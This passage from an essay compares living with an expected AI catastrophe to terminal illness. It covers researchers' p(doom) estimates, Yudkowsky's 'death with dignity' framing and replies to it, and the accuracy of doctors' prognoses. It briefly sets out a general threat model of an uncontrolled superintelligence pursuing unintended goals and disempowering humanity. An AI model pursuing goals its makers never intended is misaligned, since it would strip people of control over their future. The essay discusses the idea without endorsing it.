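# Terminal illness and palliative care as models for living with an expected AI catastrophe

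## Palliative care and the expectation of an AI catastrophe

Palliative care relieves suffering in serious illness. The doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains who provide it treat pain and breathlessness, and they also help patients with fear, hard family conversations and deciding how to spend their remaining time. Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence to destroy humanity say they feel as if they, or someone they love, had a terminal illness. What clinicians have learned about meaning, legacy, grief and continued effort may help them if the comparison is sound. A poor comparison could do harm, for instance by teaching people to accept a death that they could still prevent.

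The clinical evidence on palliative care comes from patients with cancer, heart failure and other diseases, and from their families. Applying it to a healthy person who worries about AI is an extrapolation.

### Terminal illness, palliative care and hospice

A terminal illness, such as advanced pancreatic cancer or motor neurone disease, is one that doctors cannot cure and expect to cause the patient's death. One patient may have weeks to live and another several years. A prognosis is a forecast of how the illness will go, including how long the patient is likely to live. Doctors usually start from the records of earlier patients with the same disease at the same stage. If the median survival in that group was twelve months, half of those patients died within the year and half lived longer. Doctors cannot tell from this figure which half a particular patient will be in, and their estimates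 for individuals are often wrong.

Palliative care grew out of the hospice movement. Cicely Saunders, a British doctor who had worked as a nurse and a social worker before she studied medicine, opened St Christopher's Hospice in London in 1967. She taught that dying people suffer "total pain", which is bodily, emotional, social and spiritual at once, and that a team has to attend to all of it. In the mid-1970s Balfour Mount, a Canadian surgeon, brought her methods into a teaching hospital in Montreal and called them palliative care.

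The two terms have since taken on different meanings. Palliative care can begin at any stage of a serious illness and run alongside treatment of the disease. A woman whose doctors hope to cure her breast cancer can see a palliative team about nausea and sleeplessness in the same week as her chemotherapy. Clinical trials support the view that doing so is not giving up. Hospice is palliative care near the end of life, usually after treatment aimed at the disease has stopped.

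In the United States, Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most people over 65, pays for hospice only if two doctors (normally the hospice's own and the patient's regular one) certify that the patient will probably live six months or less if the illness runs its normal course. The patient must also sign a statement choosing comfort care over treatment meant to cure the terminal illness, though Medicare still pays for treatment of unrelated conditions. Patients who live longer than six months can stay in hospice. Coverage runs for two periods of 90 days and then for as many periods of 60 days as the patient needs, provided that a hospice doctor certifies the prognosis again each time. Patients may leave hospice whenever they like, go back to treatment and return later. Since 2010, federal law has allowed children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes,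 to receive hospice and curative treatment together.

### What an AI catastrophe would be

An AI catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. After a loss of control, people might live on, perhaps for a long time, without the power to correct what happens to them.

Most people who expect an AI catastrophe expect it to come from superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Developers train such systems instead of writing out their goals, so a system may end up pursuing something its makers never intended. It could cause a catastrophe without any hostility toward people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with resources that people need to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sam Altman, now head of the AI company OpenAI, both made this argument in passages collected in *The three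 main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

### How probable researchers think it is

People in the field half-jokingly call their own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible may put it at one in a thousand or one in ten, and either way expects humanity to survive. Someone who thinks it likely puts it above one half. Only a person who thinks it nearly certain, at 95% or more, expects death in roughly the way a terminally ill patient does. Someone whose estimate is 10% is more like a patient whose doctors expect a cure but can't promise one, which is still frightening.

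AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of expert surveys. Since 2016 it has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparable disempowerment of humanity at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

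*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reprints the question from the 2023 round, which Portfolio's paraphrase of the later one closely matches. The question asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ..." of the human species. A respondent who feared a world run by machines with humans still in it could therefore give the same high number as one who feared that everybody would die. The question also set no deadline. The mean answer in 2023 was 16.2%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% when researchers had to consider only the next hundred years.

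The medians hide wide disagreement. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the 2024 round, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That seems a little strong, since about half of the researchers gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, a level of risk few people would accept on a flight.

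The sample may also not represent the field well. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Korzekwa and co-authors checked for nonresponse bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but it cannot show whether the more anxious members of each group were the ones who replied. The survey team also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list. It is unclear which way this gap skews the results.

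Smaller, newer polls also show researchers divided. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8% found it not plausible at all. A "major risk" is a much weaker claim than extinction, and nearly half of the respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of a catastrophe before 2050, defined as extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk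 at 60–80%, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little is known to give a figure.

Individual estimates of the risk span the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present-day AI, at the bottom, with under 0.01%. Other sceptics give no figure and dispute the predictions themselves. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody could prove or disprove such predictions. In the same article, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, argues that an AI trying to build a deadly virus would most likely fail because so many steps have to succeed in the right order.

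Estimates of around a one in ten chance that AI will kill all humans made the news in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on keeping AI systems to human intentions) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving his own estimate, not his employer's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low, which many headlines left out. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC the same week that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him, but that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Neel Nanda of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, gives a figure of at least 10%, which he calls absurdly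 high.

Two older estimates often cited alongside these concern something vaguer. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Both remarks appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and neither mentions extinction. A civilisation can recover from a catastrophe, so these numbers may overstate the probability that the two men assign to an AI catastrophe in the strict sense.

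Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a higher estimate, comparing the chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his estimate and Nanda's from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade says that its sample is unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he considers the death of literally everyone the most likely outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the same institute, at over 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. People with estimates near these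 have the most reason to use the language of terminal illness.

Lists of such estimates need to be read with care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives neither the dates of its figures nor the questions people were answering, and it lists Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists it as 50%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) misreports Hubinger's "within the next decade" as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. Her main complaint, that the numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them, is still fair as a description, and Hinton would apparently accept it. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, so a p(doom) expresses how strongly a person expects a catastrophe, much as a patient's private sense of her chances does.

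### The comparison laid out

Some people who draw the comparison see themselves as the patient, and others as a relative at the bedside, watching over children, friends or the world at large. The table matches the people and things involved in a terminal illness with their closest counterparts in the AI case.

| Terminal illness | Nearest counterpart in the AI case | Is the counterpart clear? |
|---|---|---|
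| Patient | Humanity, including the person who makes the comparison | Yes |
| Disease | The development of a superintelligence that nobody can control | Yes |
| Prognosis | A p(doom), often with a guess at the date | Yes |
| Doctor | Researchers who forecast the risk or try to reduce it, some of whom also build AI | **No clear counterpart** |
| Treatment | Technical safety research, regulation, a slowdown or halt in development | Yes |
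| Family | The people one loves, who face the same death | **No clear counterpart** |
| Survivors | Nobody after an extinction; after a loss of control, people without power over their future | **No clear counterpart** |

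## Two essays that describe AI risk in the language of dying

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009, that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of building a powerful AI that does what people intend. He thought survival was out of reach and wanted a goal that people could keep working towards with almost no hope of it, so he suggested that those working on alignment help humanity die with dignity. In April 2025 another LessWrong writer, who goes by Ruby, compared expecting an AI catastrophe to having a terminally ill loved one, and wanted to know how to live with the grief and fear.

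### Where "death with dignity" comes from

Oregon's voters approved the Death with Dignity Act in 1994, and it took effect in 1997 after a court challenge. The act lets a doctor prescribe a lethal drug to a mentally capable adult whom two doctors expect to die within six months, the same prognosis Medicare requires for hospice care. The patient must ask more than once and must take the drug without anyone else administering it. Washington State's voters passed a law of the same name in 2008. Supporters of these laws usually use "dignity" to mean patients' control over the time and manner of their death, while dying patients tend to use the word more broadly.

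Jeffrey Ladish wrote in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) that when he searched the web for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. He understood the phrase to ordinarily mean accepting death and no longer fighting it.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that dying with dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless battle. Answering the first of several imagined questions in his post, he called the idea ridiculous, because giving up would do nothing for humanity's chances. He also refused to pretend that he didn't regret the planet's death. But he admitted he was trying a little less hard than before. He had somewhat burned himself out when he thought the odds were closer to even, and he felt he could now be kind to himself.

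The post appeared on April Fool's Day, which left people unsure whether it was serious. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in the comments, after checking his answer with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that only two parts were jokes. One was the title, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", because an organisation can't have a frame of mind as its strategy. The other was the final answer, in which Yudkowsky cheerfully agrees with a hopeful reader that the whole post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky had included that answer as a way out for readers who might otherwise panic. Ladish wrote that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all the rest on other days of the year.

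MIRI did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's pessimism. When the colleague surveyed the research team a year earlier, only five people answered, and they estimated the chance of disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Yudkowsky now puts it at 99.5%, according to Arc magazine's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares.

### Counting dignity in bits

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit of measurement, humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With a logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit:

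log odds = log₂ ( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability of survival. Every time the odds double, the log odds go up by one bit.

If p is 1%, the odds are 1:99. Work that raises p to 2% slightly more than doubles the odds, to 2:98, which is a gain of 1.01 bits. Raising p from 50% to 51% moves the odds from 1:1 to 51:49, only 1.04 times as high, which is a gain of 0.06 bits.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
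|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 1 to 9,999, then 1 to 4,999 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99, then 1 to 49 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 to 1, then 51 to 49 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1 to 1, then 2 to 1 | 16.7 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows of the table are equal when measured in lives saved. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, whatever the starting chance. But in bits, going from 1% to 2% counts for almost eighteen times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

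Yudkowsky prefers bits because he pictures every good project as adding about the same number of them. The chance of survival, plotted against the amount of work done, then follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Starting from 50%, one bit of work raises the chance by almost 17 percentage points. Starting from 0.01%, it raises the chance by a hundredth of a point, which is what Yudkowsky meant when he joked about doubling humanity's chances from 0% to 0%. The curve also explains why he thought it right to exhaust himself near the middle and rest near the bottom. On a scale of log odds the curve becomes a straight line, so people at the bottom can see that their work has had an effect. Nobody has shown that alignment projects add up in this way, so it is probably best to treat the curve as an illustration.

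*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary by another LessWrong user, starts from the observation that people who see no decent chance of success tend to do nothing, even when some action would help more than the rest. They can try to change their psychology so that long odds don't paralyse them, which is very hard. They can persuade themselves that a plan will work. Or, as Yudkowsky proposed, they can change their goal from survival to dignity. According to the summary, he thought this the lesser evil because a false belief about one plan spreads into a person's other beliefs and leads to bad decisions.

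A changed goal can also lead to bad decisions. A higher probability of survival always means higher log odds, so a person who calculates both correctly will rank every plan in the same order. The rankings can differ if she wants to be fairly sure of gaining some dignity. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 1%, and a researcher can choose between a safe project that will raise it to 2% and a long shot that has a one in ten chance of raising it to 20% and otherwise does nothing. The long shot brings humanity's overall chance to 2.9%, so she ought to take it. But nine times out of ten it gains her no dignity, and its average gain is 0.46 bits, compared with 1.01 for the safe project. Someone who had grown attached to collecting dignity would choose the safe project, leaving humanity with a lower chance of survival.

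Yudkowsky spent more of the post on a different mistake. He imagined a reader who assumes that his clever scheme will work because, if the objections to it are right, everybody is dead anyway. Yudkowsky answered that people who make one such assumption go on to make more. Three of them, each with a one in ten chance of being true, leave a person planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. A patient who spends her family's savings on a quack cure because nothing else can save her makes much the same mistake.

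He expected that if anybody survived, it would be because people had kept facing the unpleasant reality and so could use any luck that came. He therefore ruled out both lying to keep the public calm and wailing about doom in the streets. He also wrote that he would not break his ethical rules for a plan that was going to fail anyway.

### Ladish and Turner object to the wording

Ladish now runs Palisade Research, the non-profit that interviewed AI company employees about the risk. He accepted Yudkowsky's strategy entirely but disliked its name. When he imagined someone dying with dignity, he saw a terminally ill patient, peaceful and no longer fighting. He found this image depressing and doubted he would do his best work with it in mind.

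He took his own phrase, "playing to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An experienced player who is badly behind asks which cards she could still draw that would let her win. Those cards are her outs, and she plays as if one of them were coming, even if that's unlikely. Trying to limit her losses instead may be tempting, but against a strong opponent it nearly always ends in defeat. She knows that she will still lose most of these games.

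Ladish saw that this advice could slide into the wishful thinking Yudkowsky had warned about. Because nobody knows which outs exist with AI, he said that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, whether they are alignment methods that could work, gifted researchers, or policies that would allow more time. He also thought it legitimate to work on one necessary part of a larger plan while doubting that the other parts would be ready.

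Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected more strongly in *Emotionally Confronting a Probably-Doomed World* (2022), which Ruby quotes in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025). Turner pictures his mother locked in a vault with the rest of his family and everyone else on the planet. He wants plans that will get her out, and he thinks a person looking for dignified plans is looking for something else. If defeat comes, he wants the remaining time to be "valiant and exciting and awesome".

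In the same collection, Ruby writes that Yudkowsky's approach "basically works" for him, though he would have defined dignity as log odds much earlier in the post so that nobody could mistake it for giving up. He thinks Ladish's version is mostly fine but has some tentative worries. He suspects that people playing to their outs slip into fantasy plans more easily than people trying to earn dignity. He also thinks the image of winning a game draws people towards complete plans for victory, when a lot of useful work just leaves humanity a little better off. Justis Mills, who reviewed Ruby's draft and plays Magic, gave an example of playing to one's outs: betting on a 10% event and then on a separate 30% event, for a 3% chance overall.

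Ruby has more trouble with Turner's essay. He likes its valour but suspects denial, and he would tell anybody who feels as Turner does to take time to face their estimate of the odds before going back to the fight. He also argues that Turner's distinction between dignified plans and plans that save his mother holds only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. That is correct by Yudkowsky's definition, since the most dignified plan is the one that most improves the odds. But Turner seems to worry about which plans people will come up with when they are thinking about "dignity", and the definition doesn't settle that. The researcher who passes up the long shot is an example of what could go wrong. Ruby had wanted to try everything when his wife had cancer, and he could not tell whether his motive then had been closer to Yudkowsky's or to Turner's.

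Aiming for dignity also has a practical advantage. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. Hardly anyone in Ruby's position can feel that confident about saving the world, but they can about writing a clear warning or finishing a useful experiment, so they can work hard without deceiving themselves.

No experiment has compared these framings, and the evidence for each is what people report about themselves. Among the first readers of Yudkowsky's post, one said the attitude was emotionally equivalent to giving up, another said the post had finally convinced him to work on alignment, and a third said it had made them cry. The MIRI colleague who explained the jokes thought people's minds vary too much for one framing to suit everybody, and suggested trying several.

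### Ruby's *Slow Guide*

Ruby first offered advice in April 2022, the month Yudkowsky published his post, Google announced the language model PaLM and OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. He told people to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves, and avoid acting rashly or alone. Three years later, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he still stood by this advice but thought it wasn't enough for someone who expects everyone they value to die within a decade or two.

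The best comparison he could find was having a terminally ill loved one with an uncertain but fairly small number of years to live. Recovery would be a surprise. No known treatment works, though with heroic effort he might find or even develop an experimental one.

He then extends the illness to himself, to everyone he has loved or could love, and to everyone they love. "We are all terminal," he writes. A husband whose wife is dying normally expects to outlive her, and she can expect him and their children to carry on. But Ruby can't take comfort in the thought that the people and things he cares about will continue without him.

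Two things make the loss heavier for him than for many people. He is a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will free people from ageing and other limits of the body, and until recently he thought that he and his family might live for thousands of years. He compares this to hearing that researchers have found a way to extend life enormously, then learning that you are about to die. He had also become a father the year before, and he doesn't know whether his daughter will reach adolescence. His wife wrote the baby a letter saying that they might not be able to offer her a good world, but hoped to offer her a good childhood.

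Ruby guesses that humanity has perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of being saved by some unexpected luck, so terminal illness is a fair description of what he expects. One commenter still found the comparison with cancer odd, since doctors have seen cancer kill people and nobody has seen a superintelligence do anything. That is a good objection to using the analogy to support the forecast, but Ruby mostly uses it to describe how the forecast feels, and it works well enough for that.

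He advises allowing the painful feelings and pursuing whatever one values anyway. He considers it legitimate to feel better by improving the situation, correcting a mistaken belief, or remembering the good things that exist alongside the bad, but not by believing something false or filling one's days with distraction to live as if there were no danger. When none of the legitimate ways is available, the feeling has to stay. He thinks people can bear almost any emotion, and that fighting an emotion makes it worse. A person can enjoy a meal or an afternoon with a child while feeling sad about the world, and if she stops fighting the sadness, it will often fade into the background.

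Much of this comes from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful thoughts while acting on their values, though Ruby calls his version his own take. He accepts only the feeling, and insists that he does not accept the world's situation and wants to change it. Spencer Greenberg makes a similar distinction in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He defines acceptance as no longer mentally rebelling against the facts, so that one can act. His example is a patient who is likely to die, accepts the odds, and does everything she can to improve them.

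Ruby distinguishes between harvesting value now and sowing it for later. He thinks most of the possible value lies in the future, because the future could be so large. He would still harvest some value every day, partly because the future may not come and partly because people need rest, play and company to do good work. He describes a man who couldn't afford to travel and instead ate at restaurants serving foreign food in his own city. He also points out that someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would not burn the last thousand.

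Ruby has also kept trying to reduce the danger. He calls this "creating space for miracles." He thinks his work probably won't help, but he wants people to be ready to use the opening if one of his gloomy assumptions turns out to be wrong. Yudkowsky had made the same argument. Both men follow the logic of the S-shaped curve and suggest a somewhat easier pace when the odds are very poor.

Ruby also noticed two things pushing up his estimate of the chance of doom. People often prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one, and if he were sure of doom, bad news would hurt less. Depression also makes predictions more pessimistic. He treats both as reasons to keep checking his estimate.

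One commenter thought the guide looked a little like obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person performs mental rituals to manage a fear. Here the ritual would be repeatedly reminding oneself how likely the catastrophe is. The commenter recommended exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which people face what they fear without performing the ritual, and suggested that Ruby spend a couple of minutes in private imagining that the danger was close to zero. Ruby recommends the same therapy for people who can think of nothing but doom, but he would have them face the painful feelings rather than a comforting thought. The commenter's exercise is uncomfortable for someone so opposed to comforting falsehoods, although imagining something for two minutes isn't the same as believing it. Ruby concedes that he will probably stare at the danger more than is good for him, but he thinks nearly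 everyone else stares at it too little.

### Matthew Gray's three terminal conditions

A calmer version of the comparison appears in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, where Ozy Brennan presents their article for Asterisk, a magazine with roots in the effective altruism movement. The article is about people who expect superintelligence soon and are fairly relaxed about it. One interviewee, Matthew Gray, is a board member of Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports people working on threats to humanity's survival. Gray says he has three terminal conditions: ageing, which he has had since birth; multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system; and AI. He expects each to overtake the one before. He used not to worry much about the infirmities of old age, because he expected multiple sclerosis to get to him first, and now he doesn't worry much about multiple sclerosis,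 because he thinks "the robots" will get to him before it does.

Brennan objected that they could expect another 47 years according to actuarial tables, and would be quite upset to learn they had only five. The interviewees found this naive, because a car, cancer, or a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could have killed Brennan early anyway. They agreed that the size of the danger matters, and that being certain to die within five years would be worse than having a 50% chance of missing the full 47. But in their view, Brennan had always been mortal and had been coping with it all along, and AI made that familiar problem much worse.

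Part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because an actuarial table counts deaths from car crashes and cancer. The 47 years therefore already allow for accidents and illness, and nuclear war is the only one of the three dangers that the table leaves out. The interviewees make a stronger point when they say that people already know how to live without a guarantee.

The strength of the objection depends on p(doom). Suppose, for simplicity, that a person either dies from AI in five years or lives the full 47. At a p(doom) of 10%, she can expect about 43 years on average, a loss of about four. At 50% she can expect 26, and at 95% only seven. At 10% she might reasonably take Gray's view that AI is one more danger in a life that was always going to end, but at 95% she has lost nearly everything Brennan was afraid of losing.

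It also depends on the future a person had expected. Ruby measures his loss against thousands of years and Brennan against 47. Gray, who has multiple sclerosis, was expecting a harder old age than most people, which may be one reason he can be dry about it. Doctors similarly find that a diagnosis that devastates a 35-year-old can be less of a shock to a 90-year-old.

One reader of Brennan's post thought the interviewees had missed what made an AI catastrophe worse than an ordinary death. He was trying to finish a body of work and took some comfort in thinking that people would remember it after he died. An AI that destroyed everything humanity had made would take away that comfort. Gray lists three causes of one man's death, and only the third also kills the people who would have remembered him.

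The blog post *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* was far less kind about the people in the article, and quoted several of them. Gretta Duleba recommended enjoying hot showers and escape rooms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said to "drink the good whiskey". Ben Woden, who manages operations for a fellowship programme for aspiring AI researchers, said he would prefer to die fighting, by which he meant staying in his job. The blogger concluded that these people were performing a fear they did not feel, and that the people who are really frightened of AI go to town meetings to stop a data centre from being built near their homes.

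Calm behaviour is poor evidence of insincerity. Many patients with months to live go on cooking dinner and watching television, and nobody concludes that they doubt the diagnosis. The blogger is right, though, that something is missing from this kind of dying. Brennan makes a related point in the article, calling AI doom a "remarkably cozy catastrophe" because those who worry about it mostly live in peace and comfort until it comes. Apart from people like Gray, they have no tumour or breathlessness. They may have the emotional, social and spiritual suffering that Cicely Saunders included in total pain, but usually not the physical suffering.

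### C. S. Lewis on the atomic bomb

The Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis made a similar argument to Gray's in a well-known earlier essay, "On Living in an Atomic Age" (1948). He told readers frightened of the bomb that they had been under sentence of death before scientists invented it. He said they should live as people had lived in plague years or under the threat of Viking raids, and as they themselves were already living in an age of cancer. If the bomb came, he wrote, let it "find us doing sensible and human things", such as praying, working, teaching, reading, bathing the children, playing tennis, and talking to friends over a pint and a game of darts. The passage has become popular among people who worry about AI, and Ruby thinks it was part of a winter solstice gathering that LessWrong readers hold.

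Ruby agrees with Lewis that people should go on living well and not let fear take over their minds, but he rejects most of the rest. Lewis argues that everybody was going to die anyway. Ruby replies that each year of life is precious and that he is entitled to be upset at losing decades of his own life and everybody else's. He also doesn't accept that death from old age is necessary. His reply to Lewis could also serve as a reply to Gray.

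Ruby admires the defiance in a paragraph where Lewis describes a person who decides to live by human values and go down fighting, however merciless the universe is. Lewis, however, offered this as one of the attitudes open to people who believe that nature is all there is. He thought it much better than simply having a good time, but he rejected it as well, because if nature were all there is, it would have produced the defiant person's values too. His own answer was religious. He believed that human beings don't belong wholly to nature, and so he could face the end of the species more calmly than Ruby can.

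Lewis also thought that survival was not worth having unless people could get it by honourable and merciful means, so he would have refused to save the world by dishonest ones. Yudkowsky refused to lie or break his rules too, but largely because he expected dishonest plans to fail, and he left open what one should do if such a plan really would save the world.

Ruby's main complaint is that Lewis writes about the bomb as if people could do nothing about it. Ruby leaves aside whether that was true of the bomb, but doesn't think it is true of AI. An ordinary citizen of a Western democracy can lobby her government, put pressure on companies and talk to her neighbours. Ruby thinks she should spend quite a lot of her waking time on this, though not all of it.

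The later history of the bomb suggests that it wasn't entirely true there either. In the 1950s, fear of radioactive fallout turned many people against nuclear testing, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all but underground tests. People who had only bathed the children and played darts would have had no part in that. In fairness to Lewis, he was writing to readers whose fear had taken over their lives, and "working" is on his list. Someone could have campaigned against the tests and still followed his advice the rest of the time.

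## How reliable a terminal prognosis is, and how patients live with one

People who describe AI risk as a terminal illness assume that the prognosis is sound. Researchers have compared many doctors' prognoses with what later happened to the patients, so we can say roughly how reliable such prognoses are.

### Gould and the eight-month median

In July 1982 Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist and popular science writer, learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually linked to asbestos. His doctor told him there was nothing really worth reading in the technical literature, but he went to Harvard's medical library anyway. He recalled in *The Median Isn't the Message* (1985) that he sat stunned for about fifteen minutes after reading that the disease was incurable and that half of patients died within eight months of its discovery.

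Gould suspected that most people would read the figure as "I will probably be dead in eight months", but half of the patients had lived longer than that. He had reason to expect that he would too, since he was 40, his doctors had caught the cancer fairly early, and he would get excellent treatment. He also worked out that the survival curve had to be skewed, because the patients who die early all fall between zero and eight months, while the rest can spread out over many years. When he looked at the curve, it had a small tail that ran several years past the median.

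The arithmetic is easiest with a constant death rate. Suppose that half of the patients alive at any moment die within the next eight months. The share still alive after t months is then

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/8)

| Months since diagnosis | Share still alive | Survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 500 |
| 16 | 25% | 250 |
| 24 | 12.5% | 125 |
| 48 | 1.6% | 16 |

One patient in eight is alive at 24 months, three times the median survival of eight months. The few who live a long time raise the mean to about eleven and a half months.

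A curve of this shape closely fitted the survival of 102 patients with incurable cancer in Sydney (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005, *Disarming the guarded prognosis*). The study followed them after their first visits to an oncologist, and their median survival was 12 months. The good fit surprised Stockler's team, who did not expect the curve to fit every group of patients.

Gould lived for almost twenty years after his diagnosis. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, he died at 60 of a different cancer. If median survival is eight months and the death rate is constant, the chance of living twenty years is about one in a billion, so those assumptions probably never applied to him. Either he belonged to a group of patients with a much better outlook or his treatment worked. He had pointed out that a survival curve holds only for a given set of treatments, and he was taking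 an experimental one.

Gould's belief that patients with a positive attitude tend to live longer has held up less well. He also thought that being able to read the statistics had played a major part in saving his life. But in 2007 James Coyne and colleagues reported that emotional wellbeing did not predict survival among 1,093 people with head and neck cancer. Reading the curve correctly still helped Gould, because he realised that he would probably have time to plan.

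### How accurate doctors are

Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, asked doctors who referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago for their best guess, as each patient entered, of how long the patient would live. They got guesses from 343 doctors about 468 patients, whose median survival was 24 days. They counted a guess as accurate if it was within a third of the actual survival. By this measure, 20% of the guesses were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. Overall, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3.

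Doctors who knew their patients better were more likely to be wrong. In UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000), Christakis said this was because doctors don't want to believe that a patient they know well will do badly. He thought their optimism harmed patients, who reached hospice too late to benefit much from it.

The oncologists in Sydney saw their patients earlier in the illness and predicted survival better. Stockler and colleagues asked them to estimate the survival times that 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would reach. Half of the patients lived at least as long as the middle estimate, so the estimates were well calibrated for the group. But only 29% of them came within a third of the individual patient's actual survival. The oncologists had also recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, and these may have been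 the easier cases.

Doctors can also estimate survival accurately for a group without identifying which patients will die soon. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) studied 1,833 people in England and Wales who had incurable cancer and had recently been referred to palliative care. They asked the patients' doctors how likely each patient was to be alive in 60 days. The estimates averaged 43.1%, and 43.2% of the patients were alive after 60 days. But the doctors had identified only 94 of the 251 patients who died within a week.

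*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016), which covered 42 studies, also found that accuracy was uneven. When clinicians had to choose among set time ranges, such as under or over four weeks, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study. No profession was consistently more accurate than the others.

A newer review, *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024), examined a simpler test, in which clinicians ask themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. It pooled 56 groups with a total of 68,829 patients. About 40% of patients died in the period studied when clinicians said they would not be surprised, and 89% survived when clinicians said they would be. The question is therefore better at identifying patients who will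 survive the period than those who will die. That suits its purpose of ensuring that few people who need palliative care miss it.

Scoring systems based on symptoms and blood tests help only a little. Fung, Wong and colleagues (2025) reviewed 35 studies of these systems in *Prognostic models for survival predictions in advanced cancer patients* and judged all 35 to be at high risk of bias. Given one patient who would die within 30 days and one who would not, the score that seemed to perform best could tell which was which about three times in four, while guessing would be right half the time.

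### Patients who expect a cure

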